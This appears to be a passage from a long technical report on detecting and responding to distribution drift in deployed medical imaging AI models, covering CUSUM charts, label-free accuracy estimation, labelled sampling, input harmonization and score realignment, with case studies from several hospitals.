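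The chart of daily averages signalled once, on day 37, and then returned within its limits. The CUSUM signalled two to four days after the change, depending on k, and gave no false alarms in the month before the change. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, the daily chart never signalled and the CUSUM took one or two days to signal.

The comparison may overstate the CUSUM's advantage. According to the paper, the three-standard-deviation limits came from the spread of single images. An average of 100 images varies only a tenth as much, so the limits were far too wide if the daily chart used them unchanged. A month without false alarms is also a short test. When the researchers mixed children's X-rays into a stream of adults' X-rays, the CUSUM gave several false alarms before the change.

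### One changed unit among five

If the unit with the 30% recall rate is one of five equally busy units, and the other four stay at 11%, the recall rate for the whole service is (30 + 4 × 11) / 5 = 14.8%. On a single chart for all five units, the average step is 0.148 × 0.693 − 0.852 × 0.132 = −0.010, so the chart doesn't climb steadily to an alarm. It would do so only if the pooled rate exceeded 16%.

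The pooled chart can still reach 5 through a run of chance recalls, which would take roughly 500 cases on average. The changed unit's own chart gives an alarm after the service has handled about 215 cases. The pooled alarm also would not identify which unit to examine.

The hospital therefore needs a chart for each device. It also needs one for each software version, because upgrades may reach the units on different dates, as they did in Aberdeen. A chart for the new version collects cases from every upgraded unit, so it accumulates data faster than a chart for a single unit. It has to start from the old version's normal rate, because if staff calculate a new baseline from the first weeks after an upgrade, they accept the shift as normal.

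The simulation with a separate monitor at each hospital supports this. It used four data sources to represent four hospitals. A single monitor for all four detected 55% of the batches with drift, while separate monitors with local references detected 86% on average. But when the single monitor signalled drift, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the separate ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the test data contained only 300 predictions, 18 from the smallest source.

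At Massachusetts General, separate charts for the emergency room and an outpatient operating room showed that the pandemic affected them differently. In the emergency room, the drift measure rose and stayed high. In the operating room, the number of examinations fell, the uncertainty band widened, and then no data arrived for 50 days. When examinations resumed, there was no lasting drift.

Separate charts mean smaller samples and more charts to maintain. If all five units change at once, the pooled chart needs about 43 cases in total to detect the change, while each separate chart needs about 43 of its own, or 215 across the service. It therefore makes sense to keep the pooled chart as well. Ten models on 20 scanners would need 200 charts, or 400 with a second set for falls, and someone has to set a baseline for each.

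Some groups may be too small to monitor with a chart. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used a CUSUM chart to follow a mammography model's sensitivity in simulated batches of 1,000 images. The chart quickly detected a drop when they added many more images of women aged 80 or over, or of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women. However, the dataset had only 67 positive images from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, and the researchers warn that the sensitivity estimate for this group may be unreliable. The chart also requires the correct answer for every image, which a hospital would have to wait for.

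### Tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever giving one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that ordinary tests can't do this. A standard confidence bound set to a 10% false-alarm rate kept to that rate in a single check but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring. A bound based on betting stayed within 10% in both cases.

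One way to test for drift repeatedly is to start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on each new case that the data have changed, at odds that are fair if they haven't. If the data never change, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so an alarm set at 20 units keeps the risk of a false alarm within that limit however long the test runs. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) sets its alarm at 100 units, for a false-alarm rate below 1%. In 100 trials with a change of camera angle, its method detected the change every time, after 21.8 steps on average.

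The recall example shows how the guarantee can delay detection. Without the rule that the total can't go below zero, the CUSUM becomes a betting game in which the player's money is e^total. A total of 5 is 148 times the starting sum, so the chance of ever reaching it without a real change is at most 0.7%. But the money shrinks as long as there is no change. After 500 normal cases the total averages about −21, so a jump to 30% would then take about 220 cases to reach the alarm instead of 43. A hospital that expects to run a model for years is probably better off accepting an occasional false alarm.

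Some guarantees also depend on assumptions that a new scanner could break. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimates a model's errors without the correct answers and checks whether they rise. Its false-alarm guarantee holds only if the estimates don't become more prone to false positives on the new data.

### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

A run of older patients can raise a model's rate of positive findings without any drift. Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts allow for this, and doctors already know them from monitoring human performance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that researchers have retrospectively applied a related sequential test to mortality data from the Bristol children's heart surgery unit and from Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients. The paper proposes using both the charts and the sequential test to track how often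 clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades other AI output.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried risk-adjusted charts on two commercial chest X-ray products. Some of the researchers worked for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform. Two NHS trusts each processed their own stored images (898 and 564) and shared only summary figures. The researchers first estimated each patient's probability p of a positive result from age and sex. On a chart tuned to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result, a positive result adds ln(2/(1 + p)) and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + p). A positive result therefore adds 0.64 for a patient with p = 5% but 0.36 for one with p = 40%.

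They set each chart's limit by simulation to give it about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the study. Four charts signalled. One product reported more of one kind of lung opacity than expected and fewer cases of two aortic changes. The other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. The researchers charted both increases and decreases in every finding without correcting for the number of charts, and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. Eighty such charts would give four false signals on average.

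FAMOS also looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of the 898. Most had real faults, such as poor positioning. But the researchers used the same 898 images to set the cutoff for flagging an image, just above the 90th percentile, so the method would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection. The count is therefore not evidence of drift.

All these results come from one trust because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team tried to extract the other trust's data too late. A hospital that wants to compare this winter with the last one has to keep its monitoring data much longer.

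At the second trust, the researchers could still analyse how often four radiologists accepted the AI's results. Acceptance rose over ten sessions, although neither product had changed. Figures for agreement between AI and radiologists, like those in the Assess-AI registry, can therefore change because the radiologists' habits change.

### Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes routine monitoring at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Mayo runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own, more than 10,000 times a week in total, and began systematic monitoring in spring 2024.

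| Interval | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic alerts about crashes and memory use, error reports from staff |
| Weekly | Run counts, failures, image settings and patient characteristics, partly on control charts, with alerts for new scanner models and values outside the earlier range |
| Yearly | Settings in successful and failed runs of each algorithm, opinions of its users |

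Counting each algorithm's runs was the simplest check and one of the most useful. When someone changed the description of an MRI image series, the software stopped sending the images to an algorithm that maps nerve fibres, and its weekly count fell to zero. Before 2024, the team had often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

Another fault took much longer to trace. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on scans from new photon-counting CT scanners. Its monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it included all the earlier months. Pooling data across devices dilutes changes in the same way. Staff reported individual failures, but each one looked unique. The pattern became clear only in the annual review, which compared the two types of scanner, and further analysis traced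 it to large images and thin slices. Meanwhile, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. A weekly chart of failures by scanner type would probably have shown the problem months earlier.

These failures were visible because the algorithm produced no result. Cook and colleagues give no example of a model whose results changed silently, as Mia's did, and they don't report how many of their alerts were false. Their account is good evidence that monitoring keeps a service running, but much weaker evidence that it detects a loss of accuracy.

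### What radiology departments manage to do

Mayo Clinic has a dedicated team for this work, but one of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed had done it unpaid. The radiologists' methods included shared folders for interesting errors, QR codes that open a feedback form, and surveys of staff and patients. One US radiologist used language-processing software to extract diagnoses from reports and compare them with the AI's results, but others doubted that such software was accurate enough.

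Some tools had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One radiologist objected that people tend to click when they see an error but not when the result is normal, so the clicks can't give a reliable error rate. Another pointed out that extra clicks take up time the tool is meant to save.

Other obstacles were organisational. Getting approval to share data with a supplier could be slow, and nobody had defined what counts as an adverse event caused by AI or where to report one. Chow and colleagues suggest that statistical monitoring may be rare because it needs skills that the hospitals' AI committees lack. Several interviewees wanted medical physicists on these committees.

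The interviews also produced modest suggestions, such as starting with simple manual checks and rechecking a model after any hardware or software change. Such a department could calculate a CUSUM of recalls in a spreadsheet. It is harder to record the model's result, the device and the software version in one table, and to give someone time to investigate when a chart reaches its limit.

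## Deciding whether a detected change harms results

When a chart reaches its limit, someone has to find out whether the change makes the model's results worse, which it often doesn't. The new LDH kit at Clalit shifted one feature for 18 months but changed few predictions noticeably. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether a change is detectable, whether it affects information that the model uses, and whether it worsens a stated measure of performance. A hospital logo added to the corner of every X-ray would be easy to detect, but a model might ignore it. A scanner that adds a constant to every score harms decisions made at a fixed threshold but doesn't change the AUC.

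### Six changes that left every output intact

Badea and colleagues used two public chest X-ray models with the same design, one trained on the CheXpert image collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Each model turns an image into 1,024 features, and its last layer computes a raw score for each finding as a weighted sum of them:

z = Wh + b

Here h is the list of features, W the table of weights, b a list of constants and z the list of scores. Because there are far more features than scores, the features can change in many ways that cancel out in every sum. These changes make up the null space of W. Suppose a model has three features and two outputs, with

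Output 1 = h₁ + h₂

Output 2 = h₃

so the rows of W are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Changing the features by v = (3, 1, 2) would raise the outputs by 4 and 2. To make the change harmless, the researchers subtract the part that reaches the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse, which in this example is the ordinary inverse.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Wv, the effect on the outputs | (4, 2) |
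| (WWᵀ)⁺Wv | (2, 2) |
| Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv, the part of v that reaches the outputs | (2, 2, 2) |
| v_null, the remainder | (1, −1, 0) |

An image with features (5, 2, 4) has outputs of 7 and 4. Adding v_null changes the features to (6, 1, 4), but the outputs are still 7 and 4.

The researchers built such changes in three sizes for each model's complete last layer, which has 18 outputs. No output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. A feature-based test (MMD on 64 numbers summarising the features) raised an alarm on all six changes, while the same kind of test on the raw scores for five findings raised none. The feature alarms were correct because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

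Feature monitoring can also miss a change that matters. In a follow-up with two other networks, the researchers made six changes to the features, each just large enough to add a constant to all five scores. The feature-based test missed all six, while the output-based test detected the four larger ones.

### Thirty altered versions of the same X-rays

The main experiment altered 2,000 chest X-rays in ten ways, including brightness, contrast, noise, blur, rotation and lower resolution, each at three strengths. Across the 30 conditions and two models, the feature-based test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output-based test 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms 3% to 7% of the time.

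In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by squared length) lay in the null space of the five scores and could not affect them. The remaining 13% did affect the scores, and that share was about 26 times what a change in a random direction would give.

The main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.2 for a patient who has the finding contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. To see which signals predict harm, the researchers fitted a simple formula on nine kinds of alteration in one model and tested it on the tenth kind in the other. The table shows each signal's average error divided by that of a crude benchmark, which always predicts the average harm of the other nine kinds. F1 combines sensitivity with the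 share of flagged cases that have the finding.

| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Shift in the average raw scores | 0.705 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |
| MMD on features | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

The shift in the average probabilities was the best predictor of a worse Brier score and the worst predictor of a lower AUC or F1. MMD on the features showed the reverse. The first result is partly built in, because the Brier score is calculated from the probabilities. The AUC depends on how the probabilities rank patients, which their average doesn't capture. A hospital therefore has to decide which performance measure it cares about before it chooses a drift signal. Only the Brier score had a planned significance test, so the results for AUC and F1 are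 exploratory.

The models were also weak, with AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 when the study's protocol required at least 0.75. The protocol had no rule for both models failing, so the researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and limited their claims. All the shifts were simulated, and none was meant to reproduce a particular scanner.

The two networks in the follow-up had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The feature-based test again raised an alarm on all six harmless changes, while the output-based test raised none. This difference between the tests follows from algebra and should hold for any model with many more features than outputs. The ranking of the signals is less certain, because in the follow-up the feature signals also predicted harm to the Brier score better than the benchmark did, with ratios of 0.540 and 0.588.

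### COVID-19 in Ontario chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a real change in inputs. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs, typical of COVID-19, became much more common, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The change came from the patients and their illnesses, not from how the images were acquired.

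A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change, though with a delay. The model's average AUC for 14 findings hardly changed. The model may have coped well, or the AUC may have been a poor measure of the harm. An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, while F1 for individual findings changed more. In addition, the correct answers used to calculate the AUC came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports. Its categories predate the pandemic and don't include COVID-19, so the AUC couldn't measure how well the model handled the disease itself.

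The delay was probably due partly to the small samples in the pandemic experiment, which used 500 images per side in each comparison. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced part of the new batch with images of men only. With 500 images per side, the p-value never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half the batch. With 4,000 images, it fell below 5% when they replaced 40%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

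### Confidence at two new hospitals

Guan and Zhou, who measured the input shift at two hospitals with unfamiliar slide scanners, also looked for a signal that would tell the harmful shift from the harmless one. They used the model's confidence, calculated from the predicted tumour probability pᵢ of each of n images:

C = (2/n) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

An image with a probability of 0.47 contributes 0.06 to the average, and one with 0.90 contributes 0.80. The table gives the range over 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, compared with the reference hospitals.

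| Scanner at the new hospital | Change in C | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu | −0.05 to −0.06 | −0.23 to −0.25 |
| Philips | +0.09 to +0.12 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Confidence moved in the same direction as the AUC at both hospitals, whereas the input tests had signalled a large shift at both. Guan and Zhou suggest using input tests as an early warning and confidence as evidence of harm.

The evidence is thin, however. Twenty batches from one hospital share the same scanner and staining, so the study effectively has two data points. Half the images in every batch contained tumour, but the mix of patients in a clinic varies, so C could fall because more difficult cases arrived or rise because more patients were plainly healthy. It is also unclear how large a fall in C should cause concern, since a drop of only 0.05 accompanied a very large loss of AUC.

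### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a hospital can use them to estimate the model's performance without any diagnoses. Suppose six patients have the probabilities below, and the model flags those at 0.5 or above.

| | Probabilities | Expected number with the disease | Expected number without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
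| Not flagged | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The estimated accuracy is (2.3 + 2.5) / 6 = 80%, and the estimated sensitivity is 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.5) = 82%.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the raw estimates are too high. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using labelled cases from the tested conditions. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class model, a raw score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 without scaling and 0.82 with T = 2. The program chooses the T that makes the average confidence equal the measured accuracy. A single T tends to leave a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so Li and colleagues fit one for each class. They then average the results of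 several such corrections.

Accuracy estimates based on raw confidence were off by an average of 20.8 percentage points on skin-lesion photographs from seven outside collections, while estimates based on corrected confidence were off by 3.9. The next table shows the average errors across that task and two tasks with artificially degraded everyday pictures.

| Estimated measure | Average error, best earlier method | Average error, Li and colleagues |
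|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 points | 3.09 points |
| AUC | 10.33 points | 8.08 points |
| Sensitivity | 19.37 points | 15.84 points |
| Share of flagged cases that are correct | 27.32 points | 24.10 points |

The accuracy estimates are good enough to be useful, but the sensitivity estimates are off by an average of 16 points, which is more than most of the changes a hospital would want to detect. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025), Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues extend confidence methods to measures such as sensitivity for chest X-rays. According to Badea and colleagues, Flühmann's team also found controlled shifts under which the estimates fail.

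All these methods assume that the match between confidence and correctness carries over to the new data. Li and colleagues say that nobody can estimate performance from unlabelled data without some such assumption. They found that the correction remained informative across many changes of scanner and site, but they recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe. Large disagreement between confidence measures is one warning sign.

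### Reweighting the reference cases

Another approach gives more weight to those labelled reference cases that resemble the new ones. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed a version for tables of data. As Kivimäki (2025) explains in *Confidence-based monitoring*, the program first trains a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases. If the classifier gives a reference case the probability g of being new, the weight of that case is

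w = (n_ref / n_new) · g / (1 − g)

where n_ref and n_new are the numbers of reference and new cases. With equal numbers, a case with g = 0.8 counts four times and one with g = 0.2 counts a quarter. The program recalibrates the model's probabilities on the weighted cases and then estimates performance from the new cases' probabilities, as in the six-patient example.

Giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones requires covariate shift in the strict sense, in which the same input still has the same correct answer. The reference and new cases also have to overlap. If the classifier can perfectly separate cases from two scanners, no reference case resembles the new ones, so there is none to give more weight to.

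The cause of the shift determines whether the first requirement holds. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces real activity with zeros, which changes nothing about the users. The paper compares reweighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new case with a reference case and assumes that the correct answer stayed the same while the recorded values changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

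| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline recorded zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when the shift had the cause it assumed, and otherwise it did worse than assuming nothing had changed. A new scanner resembles the pipeline fault because the patients are the same but their recorded data differ. Someone therefore has to find the cause of a shift before estimating its effect.

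Once the cause is known, a data team may be able to reproduce the change on labelled reference cases and measure performance directly. If some fields now arrive as zeros, for example, the team can set the same fields to zero in old records. Image changes are harder to reproduce because someone has to simulate the new scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this with chest X-rays. The simulated scanner changes always predicted correctly whether performance would rise or fall, and the predicted and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93. The best conventional alteration, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of 0.30. The rank correlation for the scanner simulations was lower, at 0.49, so they were less reliable for ranking the models and shifts by harm.

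### Predicting errors with a second model

A second model can learn to predict where the first one goes wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* trains such an error predictor on labelled cases and then chooses a cutoff above which it marks a case as a likely large error. On the labelled data, no more than 20% of the marked cases may be false marks. In use, the program tracks the share of marked cases, relying on the inequality

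share with large errors ≥ share marked − share falsely marked

Suppose the predictor marked 10% of the reference cases as having large errors, and that correct marks made up 8% of all reference cases and false marks 2%. If it now marks 18% of cases, and false marks still make up no more than 2% of all cases, then at least 16% of cases have large errors. The assumption about false marks can't be checked without labels.

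The predictor only has to be good enough to separate large errors from small ones. In simulated shifts on four tabular datasets, the predictors explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors, yet the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and later years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many harmful shifts the method misses.

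Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on chest X-rays, where it predicted Brier harm no better than their crude benchmark. They don't treat this as evidence against the method, because their error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation.

### A scanner that makes a model confidently wrong

A model's probabilities mainly reflect uncertainty from overlapping classes, such as when a harmless spot looks like a tumour. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) points out that they don't capture the errors a model makes because it has never seen that type of input.

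The tumour detector from the beginning, which uses only the brightness of a spot, shows how badly this can fail. Suppose that on the old scanner half the spots measure 120, of which 5% are tumours, and half measure 140, of which 95% are tumours. The model gives a tumour probability of 0.05 at 120 and 0.95 at 140, so it is perfectly calibrated and 95% accurate. The new scanner adds 20 units to every measurement.

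| Reading on the old scanner | Reading on the new scanner | Model's probability now | Actual share of tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 140 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 140 | 160 | Almost 1 | 95% |

The model now flags every spot and is right half the time. Its average confidence has risen from 95% to about 97.5%, so a confidence-based estimate shows an improvement. Guan and Zhou's C also rises, from 0.90 to about 0.95. Recalibrating on the old scanner can't help, because the model was already calibrated there. Reweighting relies on reference cases, which are mostly tumours at 140 and don't exist at 160. An error predictor trained on the old scanner predicts few mistakes at 140, so it doesn't mark those spots.

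Optimal transport would get this example right because it would match the darker half of the new readings with the darker half of the old ones. But it would be wrong if the scanner were unchanged and the clinic had started to receive brighter, more suspicious spots. The simplest clue is that the share of flagged cases doubles from 50% to 100%. This doesn't prove harm, but it shows that the optimistic accuracy estimate needs checking.

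Real scanners rarely cause such an extreme failure, and often shift the scores but leave the ranking mostly intact. Even then, according to *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), every existing method for correcting an operating point without labels depends on an assumption that a scanner change can violate.

### Labelling a sample

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by having experts label a sample of recent cases. The sample has to include cases the model did not flag, because any it missed are among them. To save work, reviewers can label all the flagged cases and a random tenth of the others. In the 1,000-person table from the beginning, they would review 170 flagged people and 83 others, and on average find 80 people with the disease in the first group and two in the second. Each of those two stands for ten, which gives the correct sensitivity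 of 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. But one missed case more or less in the sample changes the estimate considerably. It would be 89% if the reviewers found one and 73% if they found three.

Kore and colleagues warn that the sample must also change as the population does. Suppose a model raises false alarms for 8% of healthy men and 20% of healthy women. If 90% of the healthy patients are men, the overall rate is 9.2%. If the proportions reverse, the real rate rises to 18.8%, but a monthly sample that still contains 90% men will still give 9.2%. Likewise, a sample drawn mostly from the old scanner gives little information about how the model performs on the new one.

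The number of positive cases limits how soon a labelled sample can reveal a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity was p₀ and has fallen to p₁. For a test that looks only for a fall, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the usual approximation for the number of positive cases is

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% requires [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or about 69, positive cases. This calculation treats the old sensitivity as exactly known. If it was measured on a sample the same size as the new one, the hospital needs about 157 positive cases from before the change and 157 from after.

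| Fall in sensitivity | Positive cases, old value known exactly | Positive cases in each period, old value measured | Women to screen for the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 49 | 2,500 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 157 | 8,625 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 540 | 31,625 |

The last column assumes 8 cancers per 1,000 women, as in Aberdeen. The Aberdeen service found about 150 cancers a year at screening, so it would need five and a half months to collect 69. If only one of its five X-ray units had changed, it would need more than two years to collect 69 from that unit.

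These are also only the cancers that the human readers found. Extra experts can review the same mammograms, but they can't confirm a cancer they can't see. Some cancers that both the readers and the model missed will come to light only years later. An equal fall in specificity is much easier to detect because it takes only about 69 women without cancer, a number the Aberdeen service screened in roughly one working day.

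## Responding to a confirmed change

A hospital may have to act before it can measure the harm precisely, since collecting 69 cancer cases can take months. The table lists its five main options, ordered from least to most change.

| Response | When it suits | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model on the affected device | Harm is likely or unknown, and staff can manage without the model | A way to tell which device produced each input | Nobody has time for the extra work |
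| Reverse the change at its source | A setting, unit or code caused it | Access to the old version | The old version is gone, or the new one is better for people |
| Convert the inputs | The new inputs still contain the information the model uses | Cases recorded both ways, or many separate cases from each device | The conversion removes or invents detail |
| Adjust the scores or the threshold | The model still ranks cases well | A few hundred unlabelled cases, or enough labelled positive ones | The patients have changed too |
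| Retrain the model | The ranking has got worse | Many labelled cases from the new device | The model gets worse on the old device |

### Suspending the model on one device

Suspension takes effect at once and requires no data from the changed device. If a screening service stops its model on one of five equally busy X-ray units, the model keeps running on the other four, and human readers take back a fifth of the examinations. The service has to find staff for that work. At Mayo Clinic, median turnaround more than doubled when specialists had to outline arteries by hand. Someone also needs the authority to stop a model, and under the ACR–SIIM practice parameter, practices should set rules for this in advance.

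The hospital can keep running the model on the affected images without showing the results to clinicians, so that it has the scores it needs for a later correction. But if the software that decides which scores to withhold relies on a header field that is empty or wrong, clinicians will still see scores for some affected images.

### Undoing the change at its source

Engineers should usually repair a changed unit, code or default value at its source, because every model that uses the data then gets correct values again. But if someone has meanwhile retrained a model on the faulty values, the repair will shift that model's inputs again.

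Some scanner settings are just as easy to restore. If a hospital has switched to a sharper CT kernel because its radiologists prefer it, the software can process the raw measurements twice, once for the radiologists and once with the kernel the model was tested on. *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, a review of imaging with radioactive tracers, recommends more generally that centres first agree on calibration and reconstruction settings, and that any conversion of images by AI build on those settings rather than replace them.

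Reversing an update is impossible once the manufacturer stops supporting the old version. It can also undo an improvement, as it would have with the ultrasound update that helped two models rank patients better.

### Converting the inputs

A short formula may be enough to correct a single number. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 blood samples with both its old and its new kit and finds that the new result is 10 more than 1.2 times the old one. Software can then convert a new result of 250 to (250 − 10) / 1.2 = 200 before the model receives it. The software must convert only results from the new kit, so it needs the date of each test. The formula may be wrong for values outside the range of the 50 samples.

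Images need a more complex conversion, usually called harmonization. Some methods use known physics, for example by filtering an image to match the sharpness produced by another reconstruction kernel. According to the systematic review *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, such methods preserved the Hounsfield scale in CT and limited the loss of AUC between scanners to 1–3%. They require a record of the acquisition settings.

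Other methods train a neural network to redraw the image in the style of the old scanner. CycleGAN, a common design, trains one network to convert from new to old and another to convert back, and requires the round trip to return roughly the original image. This lets it learn from scans of different patients on the two scanners. The review reports AUC gains of 0.05 to 0.12 from networks of this family, but also invented textures and excessive smoothing, which are serious faults for a model that looks for nodules a few millimetres wide. Because the training rewards images for resembling those from the old scanner, the network can also alter signs of a disease that those images didn't contain.

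A converter may also work only for the scanners in its training data. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) tested several converters on brain MRI scans from three sites, using a classifier to predict each scan's site after conversion. A CycleGAN trained on two of the sites converted images well to the style of one but failed for the other, and it could not be used for the third. The paper's own method worked for all three, including the one absent from its training. For CT kernels, *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* notes that methods trained on matched pairs of images need a separate model for each pair of kernels.

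*Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* combines conversion between many kernels with corrections for slice spacing and the width of the imaged area. This method made measurements from the trial's scans more consistent, within one manufacturer's scanners and over time. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show that a diagnostic model makes the right decisions on the converted images.

Tests with human readers give some reassurance about converting new scans to resemble older ones. *Development of head-to-head and longitudinal CycleGAN algorithm for MRI harmonization* converted follow-up scans of patients with brain metastases to resemble earlier scans from another manufacturer's machine. Readers reported a change in the disease about as often with the converted scans as with the originals, and were at least as confident in their judgments. However, a model could still be affected by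 textures that the readers ignored.

Similarity between whole images is weak evidence that a conversion has worked. Amirian and colleagues scanned one phantom on 13 CT scanners and found that such measures are barely sensitive to the differences between scanners. They recommend harmonizing the tissue of interest instead.

Pritha and colleagues tested whether harmonization helps a model on a new scanner. They adjusted numerical features of their liver scans with ComBat, a standard method that aligns each feature's average and spread across scanners. A classifier could still identify the scanner afterwards, with an AUC of 0.999 compared with 0.995 before. They then tried harmonization on tissue images from four hospitals. Standardizing each hospital's features stopped a simple classifier from identifying the hospital. But the AUC for detecting tumour at a hospital absent from training fell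 from 0.977 to 0.929 with one pathology encoder, and barely changed with a general-purpose encoder. The adjustment may have removed real differences in the tissue along with the differences caused by the hospital. A hospital should therefore judge harmonization by the model's results, ideally on patients scanned on both the old and new scanners.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

If a model still ranks patients well, it is simpler to leave the images alone and correct the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues published a method for this in 2023, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It needs no diagnoses from the new device. The program collects the model's scores on a reference set and on recent cases, and then gives each new score s the value

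s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

Here F_new(s) is the share of new cases that score s or lower, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the score at or below which the same share of reference cases falls. The program interpolates linearly between the measured points. The decision threshold in this invented example is 0.50.

| Share of cases at or below the score | Reference score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
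| 90% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The old threshold of 0.50 was at the 90th percentile. That percentile is now at 0.70, so a new score of 0.70 becomes 0.50. A new score of 0.75, halfway between 0.70 and 0.80, becomes 0.55 and is still flagged. A new score of 0.62 becomes 0.43 and is no longer flagged.

Raising the threshold to 0.70 would give the same decisions as UPA, but UPA also restores the rest of the scale, which matters if doctors read the score itself or other software uses it. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on an unfamiliar scanner and 0.14 after alignment.

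One model was trained on mammograms and another on tissue images, and each model's threshold was set where sensitivity equals specificity. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for data from sources that were new to the models.

| Source | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammograms, Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
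| Mammograms, GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue images, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue images, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Only the Giotto result improved substantially. On the other four sources, alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but barely changed the index, because one rate rose about as much as the other fell. UPA never changes the order of the scores, so it can't repair a model whose ranking has deteriorated.

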